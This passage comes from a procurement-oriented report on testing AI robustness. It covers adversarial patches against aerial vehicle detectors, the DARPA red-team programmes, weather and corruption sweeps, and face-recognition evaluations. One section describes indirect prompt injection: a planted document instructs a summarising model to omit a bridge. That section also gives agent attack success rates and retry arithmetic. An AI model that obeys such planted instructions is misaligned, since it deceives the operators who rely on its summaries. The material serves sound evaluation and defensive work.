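AttackBench covers classifiers and changes spread over an image, so the ministry cannot use its rankings to choose a tool for printed patterns on vehicles. Less guidance is available for detectors. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) say that a thorough comparison of existing methods is nearly impossible because researchers have no standard way to evaluate them.

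### Printed patterns seen from the air

Three experiments with printed patterns and overhead cameras reached very different results.

| Experiment | Set-up | Result on digital images | Result with printed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car park and street, 2021 | Three cars, filmed from 40 and 60 metres | Roof patterns cut detector scores by 71% to 88% | Scores fell by 25% to 85% |
| California desert, 2022 | One Jeep, filmed by drone, mostly from about 120 metres | One detector's accuracy score fell from 0.45 to 0.00 | No effect in any frame |
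| Model vehicles, 2026 | Two die-cast vehicles, at simulated heights of up to 49 metres | Attack succeeded in 12.1% of simulated cases | No success in 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range |

The 2021 experiment *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* gave the attacker the detector's parameters and images of the exact scene. Even so, digital tests were a poor guide to which design would work best in the street. Strips of pattern laid around the car worked better than a roof pattern in digital tests but worse in the street. For one white car in sunlight, the strips reduced the detector's score to 75% of its original value, while the roof pattern reduced it to 29%.

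A lower score doesn't necessarily mean a missed car. If the alarm threshold is 0.5, a car whose score drops from 0.95 to 0.57 still triggers an alarm. The printed sheet also covered one square metre, about an eighth of an ordinary car seen from above, which puts it well outside clause (c). On a lorry 8 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, the same sheet would cover exactly 5%.

Part of an adversarial pattern's effect comes simply from covering the vehicle. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that a digital adversarial pattern on the roof cut a detector's accuracy score from 56% to 6%, but a random pattern of the same size cut it to 20%. The ministry should therefore include a random pattern in its tests, so that it does not attribute the effect of covering the vehicle to the pattern's design.

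In the desert experiment, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found no frame in which a printed pattern worked. Their paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, concluded that such attacks did not seriously threaten overhead detectors at the time. They checked for mistakes by confirming that the printed patterns caused false detections in close-up phone photographs and that digital patterns worked on the desert images.

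But the attack was poorly matched to the task. The researchers designed one pattern at a scale equivalent to 48 metres across in satellite images, then printed it 1.2 metres across. Resizing a digital pattern by about 10% removed its effect, yet they varied the size while designing only one of their eight patterns. They also chose a type of attack that creates false detections and draws attention away from other objects, but for convenience they attached the pattern to the Jeep itself. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a careless attack will fail, but only weak evidence of how well an opponent who has read the study would do.

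The 2026 experiment, *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, interprets its failures more cautiously. With no successes in 21 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3% at 95% confidence. That range includes the 12.1% seen in simulation, so the test could not show that printing had weakened the attack. Three more failures would have ruled out 12.1% if the attempts were independent, but they were not fully independent because they involved only two vehicles and three kinds of lighting.

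An opponent may also have easier options. A tarpaulin, which clause (c) doesn't mention, may hide a lorry more reliably than a printed pattern. RAND, the research organisation behind most of the desert study, cites earlier work by Gilmer and colleagues that found many threat models in this field unrealistic or contrived.

### GARD and SABER

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has funded two programmes on attacks of this kind. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), developed defences and ways to test them. A DARPA official gave the example of a sticker that makes a model mistake a tank for a school bus, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). GARD was due to wind down in the 2024 fiscal year, and DARPA passed some of the programme's tools to the Pentagon's AI office.

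DARPA's *GARD* page lists the public results, which include a testbed called Armory, a dataset of physical patterns and the ART library. DARPA (2021) said Armory relied heavily on ART for its attacks. The low AttackBench score concerned one attack under default settings, so it doesn't invalidate Armory's results, but a buyer who uses the testbed should check those settings.

An attack test should measure false alarms as well as missed objects. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* reports tests on simulated scenes with colour and depth images. An adversarial pattern cut the share of objects that an undefended detector found from 94% to 75% and raised false detections from 1 per image to more than 22. A simple defence raised the share found to 83% but still left almost 14 false detections per image. The undefended detector's 75% would meet the 70% threshold in clause (c),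 even though no operator could use a detector that produced 22 false detections per image. The test set held only 20 items, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to build a military red team, a group authorised to imitate an opponent's attacks. The reason, according to DARPA's *SABER* page, is that researchers usually test attacks in well-controlled conditions, and the attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". The risk to fielded systems is therefore largely unknown.

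SABER's red team will attack sensors, data links and the surroundings as well as the model. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a plan for nine months of exercises on unmanned ground vehicles, then nine months on drones. The programme appears not to have published results yet. One contractor, Kitware (2026), announced a two-year, $4 million award in May 2026 for work that includes physical attacks and field tests, so its findings may not arrive before 2028. A ministry buying a detector now will have to organise its own red team.

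### Hostile instructions to language models

SABER leaves out language models, as DARPA (2025) confirmed in answers to bidders. Language models need a different kind of test. Suppose the ministry adds one that reads patrol reports and captured documents and drafts a daily summary. An opponent could leave behind a document containing an instruction to omit any mention of a certain bridge. The model receives its own instructions and the documents as one stream of text, so it may follow the planted instruction. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The danger is greater if the model is an agent, meaning it can also take actions such as sending messages or changing files.

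Talluri summarises two test suites for agents. AgentDojo has 97 tasks and 629 hostile test cases. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 69% of the tasks when it was not under attack and 45% when it was. In InjecAgent, which has 1,054 cases, an agent based on GPT-4 was vulnerable 24% of the time. Both models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about a current product.

The two suites also measure different things. An agent that stops work at a suspicious sentence fails its task but does no harm, while another might finish the task and also send the opponent a file. Testers should therefore record separately whether the agent completed its task and whether it obeyed the hostile instruction.

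An attack that fails once may work the next time, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the tries are independent, an attack that works 2% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 tries (1 − 0.98^25). The chance rises to 87% in 100 tries, which an opponent could make by planting 100 documents.

An attack's average success rate isn't enough to calculate how often an attacker who can retry will succeed. An average of 10% could mean that each attempt has a 10% chance of success in every scenario, or that attacks always succeed in one scenario in ten and never in the rest. After 25 attempts per scenario, at least one attack would have succeeded in about 93% of scenarios in the first case and 10% in the second. Testers should therefore repeat each scenario and report the share in which an attack succeeds at least once, along with the number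 of attempts.

Much of the method for testing image models also applies to language models. Testers still need a threat model and an attack suited to the defence, and a failed attack still can't establish a claim of robustness, although a successful one refutes it. Talluri cites work by Geisler and colleagues on jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its own rules. Geisler's team raised the success rate against a defended model from 2% to 50% by changing the objective of their search.

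The detector's perturbation set can't be reused for a language model. Testers can limit a printed pattern to 5% of a surface, but an outsider can write almost anything in a document, and changing a single word can reverse its meaning. No verifier can cover such a set for a large language model, so the ministry has no proven minimum for the range. Gradient search is also more awkward because words, unlike pixels, can't change by a tiny amount. Software can check whether a detector has drawn a box around a lorry, but somebody may have to read a summary to notice that it leaves out the bridge.

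### Test suites, red teams and attack budgets

A fixed test suite runs the same attacks on every product, so the ministry can use it to compare bidders and rerun it whenever clause (d) requires a retest. But suppliers can train their models to resist those particular attacks, and new attacks can change the rankings. Simplified tests can also mislead. In a 2025 study that Talluri describes, Carlini and colleagues asked language-model agents to break defences for image classifiers. The agent that did best on simplified exercises solved 75% of them but only 13% of the cases with real research code. Another solved fewer of the exercises (54%) but more of the real cases (21%).

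Expert red teams search more widely and can adapt to what they find, as the researchers who broke the thirteen defences did, but their results are harder to compare. If one team breaks bidder A's detector in three days and another fails to break bidder B's in five, the cause could be the detectors or the teams. The ministry can reduce this problem by giving one team equal time with each product, and by including a model with a known weakness to see whether the team finds it. It makes sense to use a suite to compare bids and a red team before acceptance.

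There is no defence-wide suite that a contract could simply cite. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, propose an open robustness benchmark for the period from 2027 to 2029. Until something like it exists, the contract has to describe the attack test itself. It could name:

- the perturbation set, the attacker's knowledge and the outcome that counts as a failure;
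- the attack software, with versions and settings, and a trial of each attack on a model known to be weak;
- a minimum computing budget, such as 2,000 passes for each of ten random starts per image;
- the number of days that experts will have with the complete system, its parameters and a description of its defences;
- for language models, the number of scenarios and of tries at each.

The computing need not be expensive. Testing 1,000 images with ten starts per image and 2,000 passes per start takes 20 million passes. At 100 passes a second, one graphics card would finish in a little over two days. Expert time and field tests cost far more, so a supplier has little excuse for a weak digital search.

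The contract also needs a rule for combining attacks. An image should count as a failure if any permitted attack succeeds on it, because an opponent will use whichever attack works. Averaging results across attacks overstates robustness against such an opponent. Talluri tested leading image classifiers with several kinds of change and found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness.

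Testers can stop as soon as the system fails. With a threshold of 70% and 1,000 images, that happens once permitted attacks have broken 301. They cannot declare a pass early, so they should use the whole budget and report how the number of broken images grew. If the attacks had broken 180 images after a quarter of the budget, 225 after half and 250 at the end, further attacks would probably break more. The contract could require an extension whenever the last fifth of the budget breaks more than, say, five new images.

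Failures may remain even after the count of failures found stops rising. In the two-input network, a search from the original starting point would find none however long it ran. The budget should therefore cover different kinds of search as well as longer ones, and the red team should test again if the supplier changes a defence, even if the system's score on the old test suite stays the same.

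## Controlled tests under weather, sensor and terrain changes

Clause (b) requires the ministry's detector to find at least 80% of vehicles in each named weather and sensor condition. Weather isn't timed to defeat the detector, as an opponent's attack can be, so testers can change one condition at a time by a known amount and count how many vehicles the detector still finds.

### Turning "fog" into a number

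Test engineers call each thing they vary a factor and each setting a level. The ministry might choose six factors with five levels each.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Fog | Visibility of 10 km, 4 km, 2 km, 1 km, 500 m |
| Light | Bright sun, overcast, low sun, dusk, moonlight |
| Rain and snow | None, light rain, heavy rain, light snow, heavy snow |
| Ground | Grass, desert, forest edge, town, snow cover |
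| Distance to vehicle | 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 metres |
| Camera | Clean, dusty, wet, out of focus, noisy |

Physical units prevent disagreements about test conditions, because people may interpret "moderate fog" differently but not a visibility of one kilometre. They also let testers calculate how factors interact. In even fog, about e^(−3.9d/V) of a vehicle's contrast reaches a camera at distance d, where V is the visibility. At one kilometre's visibility, the camera receives 68% of the contrast from 100 metres away and 31% from 300 metres, so a fog result means little unless the report also gives the distance.

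Clause (b) names conditions but does not set levels for them. A supplier could test at 4 km visibility and the ministry at 500 metres, and both could claim to have tested in fog.

For each factor, testers hold the other five steady and plot the detection rate at every level. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* uses ten levels of fog, measures the loss from clear-air performance at each, and separates the results for small and large objects. The plot is more useful than a single score because it shows where performance falls sharply. A detector that finds 90% of vehicles at 2 km visibility, 83% at 1 km and 40% at 500 metres can still be useful if operators know when to stop relying on it.

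### Corruption sweeps

The cheapest way to vary conditions is to alter existing images with software. The alterations don't move the vehicles in the images, so the old labels stay correct. Researchers call these artificial changes corruptions.

*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors that find people in drone images for search and rescue. It applied nine corruptions, each at three severities, to two image collections, which made 168 combinations of detector, collection and condition, including the clean images. It set each detector's alarm threshold once, on clean images, and kept it fixed, as a crew would on a real flight. The table gives one detector's results on one collection at the highest severity.

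| Condition | People found |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 89% |
| Rain | 86% |
| Sun glare on water | 67% |
| Standing water | 50% |
| Camera shake | 48% |
| Smoke | 39% |
| Muddy water | 19% |
| Firelit haze | 10% |
| Dust | 6% |
| Low light | 0% |

A buyer who saw only the 36% average over the nine corruptions would not know that the detector works in rain or that it finds nobody at dusk. Only the result in rain would meet the 80% threshold in clause (b). All three detectors found nobody at the lowest light level in either collection, and changing the alarm threshold would not have helped. The failure is hard for an operator to notice, because a screen with no detections looks the same whether the ground is empty or the detector has stopped working.

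Detection rates alone would have missed another problem. Glare raised one detector's false alarms from 33 to 655 over 862 images.

Results for one corruption do not carry over to another that looks similar. Smoke and dust reduced the images' contrast almost equally, but the detector in the table found 39% of people in smoke and 6% in dust. Results also do not carry over to another camera. The same detector found 86% of people in rain in the first collection but only 6% in the second. The software scaled the rain streaks to the width of the image, and the second collection's images were about six times wider. The people in them were a similar size in pixels, so the streaks were much larger relative to the people. Suppliers should therefore state the target's size in pixels beside every result for rain or blur.

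Thermal cameras work in the dark, but detectors can perform much worse when the thermal images are out of focus or noisy. In *WiSE-OD* (2025), one version of an infrared detector scored 77 on unaltered images, 45 on out-of-focus ones and 34 on images with random noise.

Published test results can help the ministry decide which conditions to test first. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) tested drone detectors in computer-generated weather and found that snow reduced performance the most, followed by fog and then rain. This order was consistent across models, but the size of the loss varied much more between them when the test required accurately placed bounding boxes. The ministry therefore cannot use another product's figures in place of its own.

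### Do artificial conditions predict real ones?

Vinaykumar and Kamasani also ran a detector on 300 real night images from another source. It found 2 of 759 people, similar to the artificial result. However, the night images showed city streets and the detector was trained on staged rescue scenes, so some of the failure may come from the change of place. The researchers had no daytime images of the same streets for comparison.

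To try to improve the detector's performance in the dark, the researchers retrained it on artificially darkened images. Its detection rate at the lowest light level rose from 0% to 19%, and on the real night images it found 4 people instead of 2. A supplier could retrain a detector the same way, report the improved sweep and deliver a system that still fails at night.

Artificial tests can also be too harsh. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) found that corruptions designed for robustness tests generally reduced detectors' performance more than changes meant to imitate ordinary losses of image quality. A poor result in a sweep therefore justifies filming the real condition, but is a weak reason to reject the product. A good result is only weak evidence that the product meets clause (b).

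Tests with real footage work best when the ministry films the same vehicles at the same site and distance, once in clear air and once in fog. Most of any difference in the system's performance will then come from the fog. The ministry should repeat the pair at sites the developer has never photographed. Comparing a familiar site in sunshine with a new site in fog would mix two causes, as the night images did.

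### Checking a simulator against the field

A simulator builds the whole scene, so testers can place any vehicle in any weather and know exactly where it is. But generated vehicles may be easier to detect than real ones. *SimD3* (2026) reports results for a drone detector trained on a mixture of real and generated images. The detector found 81% of drones in a similarly mixed test set, but only 58% in the real images alone. It would have met an 80% threshold only on the mixed set.

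To validate a simulator, testers recreate real trials in it and compare the detector's results, condition by condition. Suppose the ministry films 300 vehicles at each of three fog levels:

| Visibility | Found in real images | Found in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 88% | 90% |
| 1 km | 81% | 84% |
| 500 m | 52% | 75% |

The first two gaps could be due to chance, but the third is far too large, so the ministry can use the simulator for fog with visibility down to 1 km but not below. Averaging over the three levels would obscure this, because the average gap is only nine points, which might look tolerable. The comparison applies only to one detector, and a retrained version may react differently to the simulator's artificial textures.

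There is little official guidance on how close the match must be. The US Department of Defense defers fuller guidance on validating data and models to later editions of its guidebook. The ministry therefore has to set its own tolerance, preferably before it sees the results. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) proposes combining evidence from models and tests of different realism throughout a programme. This makes sense if real trials check the simulations at the points that matter most, such as the level at which the detector starts to fail.

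### Covering 15,625 combinations with 25 tests

Real weather usually changes several factors at once. Six factors at five levels each give 5^6 = 15,625 combinations, so the ministry would need more than 1.5 million labelled vehicles to test every combination with 100 vehicles.

Combinatorial testing uses a much smaller set of tests, called a covering array, in which every pair of levels from different factors appears in at least one test. The six factors form 15 pairs, and each pair of factors has 25 pairs of levels, so the array must cover 375 pairs of levels. Each test sets all six factors and so covers 15 of these. At least 375 / 15 = 25 tests are therefore needed, and 25 are enough.

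The array has 25 tests, one for each combination of a and b, which both run from 0 to 4. Each factor's levels are also numbered from 0 to 4. In each test, the six factors take the levels a, b, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b, with any result above 4 replaced by its remainder after division by 5. For any two factors, every pair of levels then occurs in exactly one test.

The array's 25 tests cover only 500 of the 2,500 possible combinations of three levels. If the detector fails only in thick fog, at dusk, at a forest edge, there is an 80% chance that no test will include that combination. A failed test also doesn't show which of its 15 pairs caused the failure, so testers need follow-up tests. Some combinations, such as heavy snowfall with 10 km visibility, cannot occur. Removing the tests that contain them leaves other combinations uncovered, and covering those usually takes extra tests.

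In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how much pairwise arrays miss. They gave four models 1,500 questions about images, then altered the image, the wording or both. They used five kinds of change to each, at four strengths, so every question had 400 versions with both altered. For two of the models, 26% to 29% of the questions that passed each change on its own failed in at least one combination. Pairwise arrays of 25 tests found only 53% to 57% of these vulnerable questions. Testing the strongest changes first found 65% to 68%, and starting with combinations that had made other models fail found about 80%.

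Passing the most severe tests doesn't guarantee passing milder ones. Among questions that passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 11% to 14% failed at some lower strength. These failures were rare, though. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed on questions that had passed each change applied alone. Such a low rate would hardly affect compliance with clause (b), which allows a system to miss 20% of vehicles, but it would matter for a system that must never miss a particular object.

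Testers can also estimate results for the combinations they skip. If fog and a dirty lens act independently, a detector that gets 85% right in each should get about 0.85 × 0.85 = 72% right in both. A measured result well below 72% means the two conditions make each other worse. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) trained a second model on results for one or two changes at a time and used it to predict results for three or four. Its predictions of overall robustness were off by less than 7%, and the method needed 60% to 80% fewer runs of the model under test. The ministry could use such predictions to choose which combinations to film, but a low average error could still hide a bad prediction for one combination.

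The 72% figure shows another gap in clause (b). The detector passes in fog and with a dirty lens, but probably fails when both occur. Because the clause refers to "each named condition", a supplier can reasonably argue that the combination doesn't count. If the ministry expects to fly with dirty lenses in fog, it should name that combination as a condition.

### How closely the test data match the place of use

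A covering array gives each fog level a fifth of the tests, even if thick fog occurs on 2% of flights. This suits clause (b), which examines each condition separately, but not clause (a), because the overall detection rate depends on the mix of conditions in the test. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) proposes assigning probabilities to conditions and the links between them, then drawing test cases in those proportions. To do this, the ministry would need weather records and flight logs as well as a list of conditions.

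Testers can also use the logs to estimate how often future flights will meet conditions the logs don't cover. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) builds on the Good–Turing method, which estimates the chance of meeting something new from the number of things seen only once. If 60 of 400 past flights each had a combination of weather, light and ground that no other flight had, then about 60 / 400 = 15% of future flights will probably meet a combination that is not in the logs.

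Other methods compare the images themselves. Software first turns each image into a list of numbers that describes its content, so that similar images lie close together. One measure then links all the images from both sets into a single tree, using the shortest possible total length of links, and counts the links that join an image from one set to an image from the other:

distance = 1 − crossings × (m + n) / (2mn)

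Here m and n are the numbers of images in the two sets. With 1,000 test images and 1,000 images from recent flights, about 1,000 crossings would give a distance near 0, meaning that the sets are thoroughly mixed. With only 200 crossings, the distance would be 0.8, meaning that the test images mostly resemble one another rather than the flight images.

This distance needs no labels, so the ministry can calculate it for a new region before anyone has marked the vehicles. But it does not convert directly into a detection rate. A new camera that tints every image might greatly increase the distance without hurting detection, while a new camouflage net might hide every lorry and barely change the distance. *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation* (2021) tested a related measure on a model trained to recognise aircraft in overhead images of Southern California and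 then used in Northern California. The distance was small, accuracy fell slightly, and the images the model got wrong were on average farther from the training data. The paper suggests using such distances in "go, no go" decisions. One pair of neighbouring regions is weak evidence for that use, but a large distance is a good reason to collect labelled images before relying on the detector.

### American and French test tools

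The Pentagon's AI office runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which develops shared software for testing models. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* says that separate programmes had been building their own tools, with little assurance that the tools would work together. In France, the government-funded Confiance.ai programme developed a test method and tools. The table draws on OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* and Awadid and Robert's *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*.

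| Tool | Programme | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) | JATIC | Images with simulated haze, lens droplets, vibration or sensor faults |
| DataEval | JATIC | Measures of bias, faulty data and differences between training and operational data |
| XAITK | JATIC | Maps of the image areas that influenced a model's output |
| AIMOS | Confiance.ai | Behaviour under blur, noise and lost pixels, across models and ranges of change |
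| Non-overlapping Corruption Benchmarker | Confiance.ai | Loss of accuracy as each corruption gets stronger |

*How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, a tutorial by Kitware engineers RichardWebster and Veenhuis, shows what a JATIC sweep produces. They applied 30 levels of haze to one drone image and plotted the detector's score at each. The score fell almost steadily to zero, and small objects disappeared first. In their model report, they advise against operating above a haze setting of 1.5 without further measures.

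The ministry would need to make two changes before using this procedure for clause (b). First, testers would need to compare the detector's output with labels made by people. The tutorial compares each hazy image with the detector's own output on the clear image, so a detector that misses half the vehicles in clear air still starts with a perfect score. Second, testers would need to match the haze setting to photographs of real fog, because the setting does not give visibility in metres.

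NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026) describes the toolkit as unsuitable for certification or as the only source of validation, and listed checks of its operational realism as still in progress in February 2026. The toolkit's default settings assume ordinary colour cameras, so infrared and radar need different settings. According to the same document, adding effects one after another may not reproduce conditions that occur together, which limits the toolkit's use for combinations such as fog with a noisy sensor.

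The Confiance.ai method starts from a requirement that sets the largest acceptable change in the model's behaviour at a given strength of disturbance. Testers alter the images, run the model and compare the results with those for unaltered images. If the change is within the limit, the model passes. If it is slightly over, testers can weaken the disturbance until the model stays within the limit. If it is far over, they stop and report the failure. The main output is a pass or fail and the strongest disturbance at which the model stayed within the limit.

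That second figure is useful for restricting a system, for example to fog with at least 1 km visibility, but a supplier should not present it as a pass at the original level. Like the draft ISO standard, the method can pass a model that performs badly everywhere, so the ministry should also keep its 80% minimum. Confiance.ai's partners tried the method on weld inspection and other industrial tasks, but the results are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how well it predicted performance in use.

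### Right once, or right every time

Detectors with the same detection rate can also differ in consistency. Suppose testers film each vehicle four times, moving the drone a few metres between shots, and the detector finds 90% of vehicles in each set of shots. It may find the same 90% every time, or it may have an independent 90% chance of finding each vehicle in each shot, in which case it would find only about 66% (0.9^4) of vehicles in all four. The second detector would be better for a patrol that passes repeatedly, since it would find almost every vehicle at least once, but worse for following one lorry without interruption.

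In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of consistency in 18 large general-purpose models. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs are in a picture, and asked each model every question six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when they had to answer all four questions in a group correctly, four times each.

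The consistency score magnifies small differences between models. A model that answers a question correctly five times out of six scores 83% on single tries but 33% on consistency, because only five of the 15 ways to pick four of those tries contain no error. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by about 7 percentage points on single tries and by 29 on the combined measure.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and often involved misjudging a position or miscounting. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the scores don't predict error rates on ordinary work. But the results show why a ministry buying such a model to describe drone images should test it with groups of repeats and near-copies, and report the share of these groups it gets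 entirely right.

### A test plan for clause (b)

The ministry can begin by varying every factor artificially to identify the conditions that most need real footage. This needs little computing power; Vinaykumar and Kamasani ran their sweep on one consumer graphics card. Before any filming, the ministry should fix the alarm threshold and write the level of each factor into the clause, for example by replacing "fog" with "visibility down to 1 km at distances up to 300 metres".

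For the real images, it could use the 25-test array with 60 vehicles in each test, or 1,500 in total. Each level of each factor appears in five tests, and is therefore tested on 300 vehicles. If the results are independent, the pass mark is 252.

Even then, a detector can reach the required total for one level despite failing badly in one test. Suppose the detector finds 58, 57, 56, 55 and 26 vehicles in the five tests at dusk. It passes with a total of 252, although it found only 43% of the vehicles in the last test. If that was the test with forest and a wet lens, the ministry should film more vehicles in that combination before accepting the detector for use at dusk.

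## Independent laboratory tests of face recognition for police and borders

Public laboratories have tested hundreds of face recognition products on images the suppliers never saw, and have published the results. A police force or border agency buying face recognition can start from these results, whereas the ministry has to organise its own tests of the vehicle detector.

### Two kinds of error and one threshold

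Face recognition software turns each photograph of a face into a list of numbers and gives any two photographs a similarity score. It reports a match when the score reaches a threshold, which the operator can change. A passport gate compares the traveller only with the passport photograph. A police search compares one image with every photograph in a database, and live recognition compares each passer-by with a watchlist of wanted people.

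A false match occurs when the system pairs photographs of two different people, and a false non-match occurs when it fails to pair two photographs of the same person. Raising the match threshold makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common, so each rate is hard to interpret without the other.

Searches need a stricter threshold than border gates because every photograph in the database is another chance of a false match. If the comparisons are independent and one in a million gives a false match, the chance of at least one false match is 0.18% for a watchlist of 1,800 and 16% for a database of 180,000. British police can search about 19 million custody photographs, so at the same rate each search would produce about 19 false matches on average.

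The table shows the trade-off for the Cognitec software that British police used to search those photographs. The figures come from *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute. NPL used a database of about 180,000 photographs. The last three columns give the share of searches that returned somebody even though the person searched for was not in the database.

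| Threshold | Correct person found | False match, everyone | False match, Black women | False match, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 found less than 1% more of the right people but made false matches 12 times as common. At 0.80, searches for Black women produced false matches about 100 times as often as searches for white women. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed that difference, but the software then missed 17% of Black men compared with 1% of Asian men.

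### Withheld photographs, volunteers and masks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) describes how developers submit their software and NIST runs it on photographs that it keeps private. NIST tests all the products on the same images and compares how often they miss a match at the same false match rate. Its iris recognition test, *IREX 10*, works similarly and accepts new submissions at any time.

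Developers have submitted more than 350 algorithms to the one-to-one face test, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. The algorithm ranked 112th at comparing border photographs wrongly rejected 1.08% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in a million. At that rejection rate, a gate checking 10,000 travellers a day would wrongly send 108 to an officer. In the database search test, with false positives held at 0.3%, the 16 leading algorithms missed fewer than 1% of people, according to Policing Insight.

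The French supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had top results in the latest search test. ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026) adds that the test included a database of 12 million people and that the company reported over 40% fewer errors on visa images than with its 2025 submission.

Rankings like these help a buyer draw up a shortlist, but NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) states that naming a product does not imply endorsement. NIST tests the algorithm without the buyer's camera, lighting or staff, and the supplier chooses which version to submit.

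The US Department of Homeland Security tests the camera as well as the algorithm. In its scenario tests, volunteers walk through a mock checkpoint while staff record whether the camera captures a usable image, how long this takes and whether the system recognises the person. If the camera captures usable images of 95% of volunteers and the algorithm recognises 99% of those, the system identifies about 94% of volunteers, whereas a test on stored photographs would give 99%.

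Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* describes the department's 2022 Biometric Technology Rally as a simulated field test. ID Tech Wire reported that in another of the department's tests, a Paravision product correctly identified everyone in all the racial and gender groups. These results are several years old, so they are weak evidence about current products. The number of volunteers also matters, because with 100 people in a group and no misses, the true miss rate could still be 3%.

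Neither kind of test necessarily includes attempts to fool the system with a photograph of another person or a silicone mask. ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing whether a system detects such attempts, which it calls presentation attacks. Testers make several types of fake, present each one many times and count how often the system accepts it as genuine. They also count how often the system rejects real faces as fake, because a system that rejected everybody would stop every attack but be useless.

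The standard requires a separate error rate for each type of fake, since an average could hide a type that regularly fools the system. It sets no pass mark, so a certificate that cites it is of little use without the list of fakes tested and the results for each. In 2023 NIST tested 82 spoof-detection algorithms from 45 developers against nine types of attack, and none caught every type.

### The latest British test of live recognition

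The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video from five real police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. In the video, 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets joined the crowds and walked past the cameras about ten times each. Testers added the volunteers' photographs to about 180,000 custody photographs, balanced by ethnicity and gender, and ran Corsight's software on the video. To count false alerts, they removed the volunteers' photographs and ran the software again.

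The custody set was much larger than any watchlist police had used, which made rare errors easier to see. The table divides the false alert rates by ten, as the laboratory did, to scale them to a watchlist of 18,000.

| Threshold | Wanted people recognised | False alerts in the test | Expected rate, everyone | Expected rate, Black women | NPL's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1 in 830 | 1 in 200 | Not equitable |
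| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 375 | Not equitable |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 1,200 | Equitable |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 3,000 | Equitable |

NPL calls a system equitable if any statistically significant difference between groups has negligible consequences for the people affected. It took its limit from British police guidance, which suggests a false alert rate below 1 in 1,000. With a watchlist of 1,800, the system also passed at thresholds 45 and 50.

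The evidence for the verdict at 55, a setting police have used, is weak. The seven false alerts involved three people, and the published averages imply that one Black woman set off five of them in her ten walks. NPL found no significant difference between groups, but the test included only 60 Black women. One woman in 60 being prone to false alerts at this setting is consistent with a rate among Black women anywhere from almost zero to 9%. Having the same 60 women walk past more often would do little to narrow that range, just as more footage from the same drone flight adds little to a test of the vehicle detector.

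The recognition rate also varied between deployments, from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus. This difference was statistically significant, though different volunteers took part on different days. Every day was bright and sunny, and the volunteers were told not to look down at their phones near the camera. The test therefore provides no evidence about rain or dusk, or about people who avoid the camera.

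Even when the false alert rate is low, a substantial share of alerts can be wrong. About 35,000 people passed the cameras on one of the test days. With a threshold of 55 and a watchlist of 18,000, a crowd of that size, similar to the volunteers, would set off about six false alerts. If 20 wanted people also walked past, the system would recognise about 18 of them, so about a quarter of its 24 alerts would be wrong.

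### What police and the Home Office did with the results

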